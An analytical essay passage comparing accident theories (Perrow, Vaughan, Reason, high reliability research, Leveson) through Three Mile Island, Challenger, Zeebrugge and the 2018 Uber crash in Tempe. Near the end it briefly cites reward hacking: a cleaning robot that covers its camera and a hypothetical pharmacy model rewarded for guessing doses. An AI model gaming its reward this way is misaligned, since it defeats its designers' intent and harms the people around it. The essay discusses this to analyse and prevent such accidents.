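The commission put most of the blame on the operators but also criticized their training. Perrow replied that cutting the flow of water became an error only in retrospect. The operators had to decide before they could know what kind of accident they were in, and some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, shared their fear of overfilling the pressurizer.

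However, his own article contains evidence that people had foreseen the accident. In September 1977, the same type of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency flow. The plant was running at only 9% capacity, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated wrote a memo warning his colleagues about the mistake, but it circulated inside the company for well over a year without reaching the plants. An engineer at another utility had separately written a report on how such an accident could unfold, and it reached both the regulator and the manufacturer.

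Three Mile Island meets Perrow's definition only if "unanticipated" means unanticipated by the people in the control room, because others had already thought of the interaction. Perrow answered that warnings stand out only after an accident. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports a year, and nobody could tell in advance which ones mattered. He also reported that after the accident Babcock & Wilcox told plants to keep the emergency water flowing, and that this instruction proved dangerous at another plant a few months later and had to be largely reversed. This is good evidence that the warning did not contain an easy solution, but it does not show that the accident was unforeseeable. Some later theorists have used the same memos to argue that Three Mile Island was a failure of management.

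### A plant with 100 parts

A calculation with invented numbers, which is not Perrow's own, shows why he thought such accidents were inevitable in some systems. Suppose a plant has 100 parts, and each is out of order on 1% of days, independently of the rest. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of parts, and the chance that both parts of a given pair are down on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The number of pairs down together therefore averages about 0.5 per day.

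Nearly all of these coincidences are harmless. But if one pair in 1,000 interacts in a way that causes an accident, the plant has about five dangerous pairs. The daily chance of an accident is then 0.5 / 1,000, or about 1 in 2,000, which means one accident about every 5.5 years on average. This can happen even if nobody is careless and no part is unusually unreliable.

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

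| Plant | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| 100 parts, each down on 1% of days | 5.5 years |
| 200 parts, each down on 1% of days | 1.4 years |
| 100 parts, each down on 0.5% of days | 22 years |
| 100 parts, each down on 1% of days, and staff stop nine in ten harmful interactions in time | 55 years |

Doubling the number of parts makes accidents four times as frequent, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Better parts greatly reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. With loose coupling, shown in the last row, failures interact just as often, but the staff usually have time to step in.

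Finding and separating the dangerous combinations in advance is difficult. An engineer could perhaps check 4,950 pairs, but 100 parts also form 161,700 groups of three and nearly four million groups of four. Real plants are much larger. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that theirs had one or two thousand valves alone. Many industries have become safer by fixing the cause of each accident after it happens, but these repairs can also add new dangers. Suppose each repair adds ten parts, such as alarms and backup pumps. After the first repair, the plant has 110 parts and 1,045 additional pairs, about one of which will be dangerous, so the repair adds about as many hidden dangers as it removes. Perrow thought that real safety devices often added to the complexity that caused the trouble.

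The calculation underestimates the plant's risk because real failures are often not independent. In the invented pharmacy case, one database breakdown both blurred the prescription and disabled the check. Shared causes like this make parts fail together far more often than they would by chance.

The example also shows that an accident can be "normal" for a system and still be rare. Perrow writes in *Normal Accidents*, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." The plant with 100 parts has no accident on 99.95% of days, but its design makes one practically certain in the long run.

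Perrow's theory gives no time frame for the accidents it predicts, which makes it hard to test. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* cited an NRC estimate of at least a 50% chance of a nuclear accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005. The NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Forty years without a worse US accident may mean that the reforms after 1979 worked, or that such accidents are rarer than people feared, and the theory is compatible with both explanations.

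### Disasters that were not system accidents

Readers often assume that any great technological disaster is a system accident. Perrow disagreed. In *Accidents, Normal*, he discusses four famous disasters that followed the publication of his book or happened in the same year:

- the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*
- the leak of poison gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which by his figures killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people
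- the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union
- the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska

Perrow concluded that none of these disasters was a system accident. In every case, designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes, and the disaster was clearly avoidable.

An accident in a complex, tightly coupled system can still have a cause that people knew about and left alone. Encyclopedia.com's entry overlooks this when it presents *Challenger* as a confirmation of Perrow's analysis because the shuttle was complex and tightly coupled. The same entry mentions that engineers knew the rocket seals could fail at freezing temperatures and could not persuade their managers to postpone the launch. The owners of a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, likewise knew how dangerous dioxin was before an explosion spread it over the neighboring community, and Perrow classed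 that disaster as a component failure accident.

In the purest system accident, by contrast, nobody makes a serious mistake or is under pressure to produce more or work faster. Such pressure can still contribute to system accidents, because it causes more small failures, which then have more chances to interact. Three Mile Island was not a pure case either. Perrow thought that people throughout the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he claimed that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had.

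The amount of harm doesn't reliably show whether something was a system accident. Perrow did not consider Bhopal a system accident, though it killed thousands, and his leading example of one had no detectable effect on anybody's health. He came to think that catastrophes need their own explanation. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly but were not, for reasons such as the wind blowing the other way or few people living nearby. Like a system accident, a catastrophe therefore depends on a coincidence, but largely of conditions outside the plant.

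### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

Perrow did not think better management could remove the risk of system accidents, because complexity and tight coupling make opposite demands on an organization. In a tightly coupled plant, people have to respond at once and in the prescribed way, which requires central control. In a complex plant, the operators may be the only ones who can work out what is happening, so they need the freedom to depart from the rules. A plant that is both complex and tightly coupled needs central control and operator freedom at the same time, and Perrow could not find a way to provide both.

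Perrow therefore asked which technologies were worth the risk. He paid special attention to who would be harmed, distinguishing a system's operators, its users, bystanders, and future generations. Operators and users accept some of the risk, at least in principle, and get something in return. Bystanders have little choice about being exposed to it, and future generations have none.

His recommendations rest on a second chart, which compares each technology's potential for catastrophe with the cost of doing without it. Piccard describes three groups:

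- Nuclear weapons and nuclear power have enormous catastrophic potential and affordable alternatives, so Perrow would abandon them.
- Some marine transport and research on recombinant DNA should continue under strict limits.
- Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic are worth tolerating and improving.

The chart includes the potential for component failure accidents as well as system accidents, so the case against nuclear power is broader than the claim that system accidents are inevitable. It would still have some force if every future accident were preventable.

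The case also depends on how Perrow defines an accident. He left out ordinary pollution, since a power plant that releases smoke is working as intended. In his book he suggested solar power and "safe coal-fired plants" as replacements for nuclear power. The reviewer in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* called his neglect of gradual damage a serious weakness. It matters here because coal smoke can harm a great many people without causing an accident in Perrow's sense, so a chart of catastrophic potential makes coal look safer than it is.

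Perrow later put more emphasis on redesign. In *Accidents, Normal*, he recommended making companies pay the full cost of their accidents, reducing the size of dangerous plants, moving them away from cities, and loosening the connections within them. For example, he saw no engineering reason to store spent nuclear fuel in pools on top of a reactor, where a power failure could turn one emergency into two. He still thought some plants should close.

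He also became somewhat more optimistic about the world outside the plant. Before January 1, 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off a chain of failures across banks, power grids and transport. Programmers fixed many of the faults in advance. Others caused failures in places such as cash machines, traffic lights and power plants, but these failures stayed isolated. Perrow found this very reassuring and concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

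## Organizational accidents of other kinds

Perrow left *Challenger*, Bhopal and Chernobyl out of his theory because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Other researchers made disasters like these their main subject and asked why a competent organization would leave a danger in place for years. Their answers differed. In a 2010 report, SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, described six perspectives on "organisational accidents", including Perrow's. In this broad sense, an *organizational accident* is any accident that researchers explain by how organizations work, and a system accident is one kind.

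### A known danger on the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew. In unusually cold weather, the rubber-like O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets failed, and hot gas burned through the booster's wall. In a teleconference the night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to launching in the cold, but NASA went ahead. A presidential commission found that O-rings had been coming back from flights damaged for years. Its report described managers who broke rules to keep to the schedule and hid the engineers' objections from their superiors.

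The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the Challenger disaster as a case of organizational misconduct, but the evidence changed her mind. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she studied the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that NASA's staff had followed the rules in each case. In 1985, for example, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters after heavy O-ring damage, and the project manager then waived it before each of that year's remaining flights. At NASA, a launch constraint only required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had completed that review. Members of the commission investigating the disaster took "waive" to mean "ignore".

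The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters, and accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. Before the first flight, NASA had acknowledged that its engineers could not remove every risk from such an experimental craft, and it required them to judge whether each remaining risk was acceptable.

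Vaughan called her explanation the *normalization of deviance*, the process by which people in an organization gradually come to accept a recurring anomaly as normal. When engineers first found O-ring damage after a flight, they treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analyzed it, decided the risk was acceptable, and set a numerical limit on the damage they would tolerate. The next flight succeeded, so the decision became a precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more damage. The engineers who opposed the last launch had prepared the earlier risk assessments.

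The phrase has since become popular, often with a slightly different meaning. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains it as the process by which departures from norms, in this case safety protocols, become ingrained. But Vaughan's main discovery was that NASA's staff had obeyed their protocols. The condition of the O-rings deviated from expectations, while the staff's conduct looked deviant only to outsiders and, after the accident, to the staff themselves.

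Vaughan gives two reasons why this went on for almost a decade. One is pressure to produce. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget and measured its success by efficiency. Engineers are also trained to balance safety against cost and schedule. A booster manager told her that parachutes had taken up far more of the working day than O-rings, because if the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings."

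The other reason was how information traveled. Flights with damage alternated with flights without any, so the warnings were mixed. Before each launch, engineers at the lowest level of review argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the matter was covered in two pages and ten minutes.

Vaughan concluded that the *Challenger* disaster was a mistake and that nobody had committed misconduct. She thought that firing people would not prevent another one, because their replacements would face the same pressures. In her 1996 book she warned that NASA was again short of money and putting economy first. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, after foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that NASA had known for two decades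 that the tank shed foam. Because Vaughan had named the causes in advance, *Columbia* is better evidence for her theory than *Challenger*, which she explained afterward, though it is only one accident and she had not predicted when it would happen.

Vaughan's account makes it harder to say that any particular person could have avoided the disaster. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, objected to this, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection has some force, because the culture at NASA had not made it impossible for him to recognize the danger and argue against flying on the last night, even though he had accepted the earlier damage. But the commission made the choice look simpler than it was, because it called only seven of the fifteen working engineers in the teleconference to testify, all of whom had opposed the launch.

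### Holes in the defenses

The psychologist James Reason used "organizational accident" in a narrower sense. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), he distinguished it from an individual accident, in which the person who makes the mistake is often also the one hurt and has little protection from the danger. An organizational accident happens in a complex system with many layers of defense, such as a nuclear plant or an airliner. It has several causes, involves people at different levels of the company, and can harm people who had nothing to do with it.

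Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares each layer of defense to a slice of Swiss cheese. A layer may be an alarm, a procedure or an alert nurse, and each has holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in all the layers briefly line up. Some holes come from *active failures*, which are errors and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots and surgeons. Others come from *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and other decision-makers build into the system and that can lie dormant for years. Reason adds that the decisions behind these conditions are not always mistaken.

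A hypothetical example illustrates why Reason worried about the decisions of senior managers. Suppose a plant has four layers of defense, and each independently has a hole 10% of the time. All four holes line up 1 time in 10,000. If one layer gets worse and has a hole 20% of the time, the risk doubles to 2 in 10,000. But if managers cut staff and training throughout the plant, and every layer has a hole 20% of the time, the risk rises to 16 in 10,000. Reason argued that only an organization's culture reaches every layer in this way.

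One of Reason's main cases is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) attributes the open doors to a bizarre combination of errors by an overworked crew. But the ship was short of staff, and its managers were pressing the crew to keep to a tight schedule. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had also left the ship with its nose down. The official inquiry concluded that the crew had inherited problems created by poor design and bad management.

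Reason also cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which identified 387 root causes of 180 significant events at nuclear plants. The institute attributed 52% of the causes to human performance and 33% to design. Reason calculated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the causes. He seems to have counted only failures to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance problems. Another 18% of these problems were attributed to a lack of knowledge or training, and some of those probably involved operators' mistakes too, so 8% is a low estimate. Even so, most of the causes clearly originated outside the control room.

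Reason agreed with Perrow that nobody can foresee every combination of failures, but he thought safety staff could often prevent accidents by finding and closing the holes in a system's defences, even without knowing how those holes would line up. For example, a manager can discover that a ship is short of staff without predicting that someone will forget to close the bow doors on a day with a high tide.

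This argument depends on finding latent conditions before an accident, and Reason admitted in 1990 that his theory would fail if investigators could recognize them only afterward. He later gave examples of weaknesses that people had known about beforehand. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. The bank's treasurer later said that balancing the books should have come first, "but there was always something else more pressing".

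Such examples show that managers sometimes know about a dangerous weakness and leave it alone, but not how often this ends in disaster, because Reason chose them from organizations where it did. *Accidents, Normal* describes the same problem in accident investigations. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame them, and nobody examines the plants that had both conditions and no accident.

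Reason's use of "system accidents" can mislead readers who know Perrow. In 2000 Reason presented his Swiss cheese model as a model of "system accidents", but he meant any accident that gets through several layers of defense. That includes cases like Barings, where people knew about the weakness and did nothing. Perrow would have called many of these preventable component failure accidents.

### Organizations with few accidents

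Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to have remarkably few accidents. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dates the start of this work to the mid-1980s, when she was working with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. They called their subjects *high reliability organizations*. The first they studied were the US air traffic control system, the electricity system of a California utility, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers.

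These researchers define an organization by the accidents it avoids, but have no special definition of an accident. Roberts suggested calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization would pass, since one can imagine a possible failure every second of the day. They would rather compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. They add that landing on an aircraft carrier has a relatively high accident rate, but give no figure.

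Electric utilities and air traffic control seemed to stay safe by relying on long training and stable teams. Aircraft carriers had neither, but Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that the Navy ran them very well with young, inexperienced crews, even though half of each ship's officers left every year.

Part of the explanation is that the organizations the Berkeley group studied switched between central control and operator freedom, which is an answer to Perrow's dilemma about the two. On an ordinary day, people followed the hierarchy and the standard procedures. When the workload rose, authority passed to whoever had the relevant skill. In an emergency, everyone took up duties they had rehearsed.

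Reason writes that when an air traffic controller had too many planes on the screen, the researchers saw colleagues gather around without being told, watch for danger, and point at it, saying very little. They drifted away once the traffic eased. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. At least three people controlled the setting of the gear that stops a plane on deck, so that one person's mistake alone would not cause a crash.

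Weick called reliability "a dynamic non-event". It is dynamic because people keep making small corrections, and a non-event because nobody notices when nothing goes wrong. An organization can therefore come to believe that it is safe by nature and stop making the corrections. Weick and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such findings into advice for managers, which *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarizes. The advice includes learning from near misses and paying attention to small surprises, such as a refinery pump that keeps breaking down.

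High reliability researchers claim that the right training, priorities and habits can make catastrophes extremely rare, even with hazardous technology, but not that good organizations never have accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this claim against Perrow's theory in a 1993 book on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found high reliability theory the weaker of the two.

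Sagan's main contribution was to add organizational causes to Perrow's technical ones. Decision-makers had limited information and attention, and rival groups within the military had their own interests to protect. As a result, training was ineffective, people often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew made matters worse. High reliability researchers had counted on organizations to learn from accidents. This summary is Perrow's, and he had an obvious stake in Sagan's findings. A defender of high reliability theory could reply that none of the near misses ended in an accidental nuclear explosion.

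### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, defines an accident as an event that is "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)" and causes at least a specified level of loss. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* also uses this definition. The people analyzing the system decide what level of loss counts. The definition does not require a failure or a surprise, so it covers events that Perrow's definition of a system accident leaves out. For example, the vase breakage that the cleaning robot causes each month can be an accident in Leveson's sense, even though the robot's makers expected it.

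Dulac, Marais and Leveson give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, as an example of an accident in which no component failed. As the lander descended toward Mars, it unfolded its legs, and the movement produced false signals in its sensors. The programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other. Perrow might count this as a design failure, but he would call it a system accident only if there had been at least one more failure.

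Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first identify the *constraints* that keep a system safe, such as a rule that the lander's engines must stay on until it reaches the ground. They then ask who or what enforces each constraint. Any person or program that controls part of a system also needs accurate information about the system's current state. The lander's software lacked this, since it registered a landing while the craft was still in the air. On this view, an accident happens when the controls do not enforce the constraints, and a broken part is only one possible reason.

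The same method applies to governments. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had earlier closed a government laboratory that tested the water, and private companies had taken over the work. No rule required these companies to report bacteria to the responsible ministries, so officials no longer received the information they needed to step in, even when a laboratory did its job perfectly.

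Leveson and her colleagues also apply this reasoning to Zeebrugge. They cite an analysis by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, in which different people decided on the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how their choices would combine. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own. Reason also blamed decisions made far from the crew, but he mostly looked for defects in them. The difference matters to an investigator because correcting defective decisions is not enough when reasonable ones combine badly, and someone then needs the authority and information to coordinate them.

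Leveson classifies the Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-events model, as does *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. Dulac and colleagues object that in such models, an engineer who adds a barrier only adds another thing that can fail. They describe fairly how the model's slices work, but they underrate Reason's latent conditions, which can result from decisions that were sensible at the time.

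### Are accidents inevitable?

Dulac and colleagues reject Perrow's conclusion that some systems are bound to have accidents. They think he reached it because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, or adding backups in case a part fails. They agree with him that backups add complexity and can encourage people to take risks. NASA launched *Challenger* partly because each joint had a second O-ring, but when the first ring failed, the second failed too.

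But engineers have other remedies, some of which make a system simpler. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. They also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing all the ways a ship might sink.

Perrow had answered part of this criticism about a decade earlier, when he recommended redesign in *Accidents, Normal*. The article mentions Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors, which were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. US companies had enlarged a design from the Navy's small reactors to produce cheaper power. So Perrow did know of a remedy other than redundancy, at least in his later work.

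The two sides are closer than the word "inevitable" suggests. Perrow's claim is about systems that remain complex and tightly coupled, and several of the remedies that Dulac and colleagues propose would change those properties. Dulac and colleagues also accept that simpler designs often mean giving up some efficiency. The two sides still disagree about whether monitoring and better controls can make a complex, tightly coupled system safe enough and, if not, whether its owners will pay for a safer design.

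Leveson is more hopeful about what engineers can do, though she writes in *Safety III* (2020) that in 40 years she never met an engineer who believed that everything could be foreseen and prevented. Perrow was more pessimistic about owners. He described a reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring safe buildings. It cut back on inspectors and encouraged the remaining inspectors to accept riskier properties, which brought in more premiums to trade with. More buildings burned or exploded, but the company's trading profits exceeded its losses.

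Dulac and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of high reliability research. They argue that the Berkeley group had studied systems that were neither very complex nor tightly coupled, so the systems' good records do not contradict Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or send planes elsewhere. La Porte and a colleague had themselves written that such organizations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". The space shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, counting those with a backup, and NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

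The carriers also had an unusually simple choice between safety and performance. Their purpose in peacetime was to train crews and land planes safely, so they lost little by cancelling flights in bad weather. NASA had to meet deadlines to justify its budget. Before the *Columbia* accident, it gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch needed to complete the International Space Station. Dulac and colleagues doubt that managers, whatever they announce, can get everyone to put safety first under that kind of pressure.

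Perrow agreed about air traffic control, but the objection does not cover all the later research. Reason's list of high reliability organizations includes nuclear power plants, the most extreme case on Perrow's chart. A long enough good record at those plants would count against Perrow, but Reason describes the organizations on his list as having almost no catastrophic failures "over several years", which is too short. Even the invented plant that averages one accident every 55 years has about a 91% chance of going five years without one.

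The remaining objection is that high reliability researchers use the word "reliable" ambiguously. Engineers call a component reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a reliable component can still cause an accident. The operators at Three Mile Island were reliable in this sense when they followed their training and cut the flow of water. An operator who breaks a bad rule and prevents an accident is safe but unreliable in this sense. High reliability researchers admire such operators and call them reliable, so it is hard to tell whether the researchers recommend obedience or good judgment.

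The table compares the kind of accident that each theory mainly describes.

| Theory | Must something fail? | Did anyone know of the danger? | Could anyone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrow's system accident | Yes, at least two things, which may include the design | Not the people who had to respond, though others may have | Not by managing the same system better, but possibly by redesigning or abandoning it |
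| Vaughan's normalization of deviance | Yes in her main case, where the O-rings failed | Yes, and they had come to regard it as acceptable | Yes, by changing the pressures and the flow of information, but not just by replacing people |
| Reason's organizational accident | Yes, several defenses, though the decisions behind the gaps may have been sound | Often they knew of some gaps, but not how these would line up | Often, by finding and closing the gaps beforehand |
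| High reliability theory | Usually, when people make errors and nobody catches them in time | Sometimes, if staff had noticed early signs of trouble | Nearly always, with the right training, priorities and habits |
| Sagan's version of Perrow's theory | Yes, as in Perrow | Sometimes, from earlier accidents and near misses | Not reliably, because group interests and limited attention get in the way of learning |
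| Leveson's control model | No, every component may work as specified | Possibly, since an accident can be expected | Usually, by designing and enforcing the right constraints |

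## One crash described under each definition

In Perrow's scheme, a typical machine learning accident is a component failure accident. A wrong objective function is a design failure, and design is one of the six sources of failure he identified. When the cleaning robot covers its camera and an employee slips on the coffee, the wrong reward is the only failure. A system accident requires at least two, so this is a component failure accident even if the result surprises the designers.

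The classification matters because Perrow thought component failure accidents were preventable. He argued that accidents are inevitable when they come from interacting failures, so his argument does not show that reward hacking is inevitable. But reward hacking may be harder to prevent than the component failure at the Fermi reactor, where a piece of sheet metal came loose. Engineers know how to fasten sheet metal, whereas Amodei and colleagues presented their five problems as research questions. A developer cannot always avoid an accident by being careful if nobody has solved the problem behind it.

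A wrong objective can also be one failure among several. In the invented pharmacy case, the reward encouraged guessing, but the wrong dose reached the patient only because the checking program let it through. In a real case, a fatal crash in 2018, faulty software combined with other failures.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. These details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the National Transportation Safety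 Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

Uber's system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path from what such objects usually do and where this one had been. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would probably continue along it. But whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. It treated anything in the "other" class as stationary.

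| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
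| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and too late to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
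| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed somewhat near the end only because the system had already planned a right turn at the next intersection. The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her movement if her classification had stayed the same, but each change erased the record of her steady movement toward the car's lane.

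Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake hard for no reason. When only hard braking could prevent a collision, the system waited for a second so that it could check the danger or the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

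The car would probably have hit the woman even without this delay. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 meters per second squared, and had limited its rate of increase to 5 meters per second squared in each second. Full braking would therefore have taken up to 1.4 seconds to reach, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from these figures suggests an impact at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The lower speed might have improved her chance of surviving, but the system had lost most of the useful time earlier, when it detected her but did not predict that she would cross.

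The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could easily misinterpret signals, and the car's brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its brake switched on, in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably too favorable, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. However, when a British research group ran a similar test with a real car and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

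The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with one second left. She told NTSB, according to its preliminary report, that she had been monitoring the system's screen and had not been using either of her phones. Her streaming records and the log from the screen contradicted this. NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

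Uber had put two people in each car. In the fall of 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without any experience in safety management.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with inattentive operators as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also mentioned Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

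### As a machine learning accident

The crash looks like a standard machine learning accident, because nobody intended the harm and the system failed to recognize a person. A researcher using the 2016 categories might suspect distributional shift. Perhaps the training data contained many pedestrians and cyclists but few people pushing bicycles at night. This is only a guess, because the NTSB does not discuss the training data or the objective function.

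The software had two flaws in how it predicted movement. It discarded an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it did not consider that a pedestrian might be trying to cross outside a crosswalk. Engineers could make both mistakes in a program that used no machine learning. The crash counts as an accident under the definition in the 2016 paper's abstract, which mentions only poor design. Under the narrower definition in the introduction, it counts only if the misclassification came from the objective or the training, or if the prediction flaws were implementation errors related to machine learning.

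The remedy on this account is better software. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it kept an object's history and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When the company simulated the crash with the new version, the system recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the software would handle pedestrians in other unusual situations, because the engineers already knew which scene it had to get right.

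A researcher who stopped here would leave out the operator, the supervisors and the disabled Volvo brake. The researcher would also have no reason to ask why Uber had sent an unfinished system onto a public road with one person as the main safeguard. The NTSB considered software mistakes normal at this stage of development and criticized Uber for not preparing for them.

### As a system accident

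The case for calling the crash a system accident would start with the combination of failures. An attentive operator could have made up for the software's mistakes, and the Volvo brake could probably have made up for an inattentive operator. The system was also tightly coupled, at least in an emergency, because less than six seconds passed between the first detection and the impact.

Some of the interactions were the kind that interested Perrow. Two radar systems on the same car could interfere with each other because they shared frequencies. The operator and the software weren't independent safeguards either. The NTSB cites research on *automation complacency*, which found that people monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and each uneventful trip made it easier to believe that the system didn't need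 watching.

Even so, the crash fits Perrow's definition poorly. Uber's engineers had anticipated the radar interference and switched off the Volvo brake because of it. They had also made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, so they could easily have predicted what would happen if the operator looked away. The interaction between the changing classifications and the discarded history is the best candidate for an unanticipated one, but the NTSB does not report whether anybody at Uber had foreseen it. The failures were not all small either, since the operator was watching television and the company hardly ever checked. Perrow would probably have called this a component failure accident.

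His approach still suggests useful remedies, especially loosening the coupling. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The car in Tempe had been about 350 feet from the woman when it first detected her, and at 25 mph it would have needed about 9.5 seconds to cover that distance instead of 5.6. Its stopping distance would also have been about a third as long.

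Uber also changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo brake could stay on. This added a backup but required new rules for which system's braking command takes priority. Perrow often warned that safety devices make a system more complex, although the extra brake was very probably worth it here. He would also have asked whether the tests needed to take place on public roads. The woman was a bystander who had not agreed to take part in them.

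An investigator who follows this approach looks for surprising combinations, and so may pay too little attention to what people at the company already knew.

### As a known danger left uncorrected

Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. Its training course for operators included motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as something a pedestrian might intend to do.

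Uber also knew that some operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 doing so on video, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Managers usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the real number was probably higher. During the same period, the company removed the second person from its cars. The operator in the Tempe crash had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of her.

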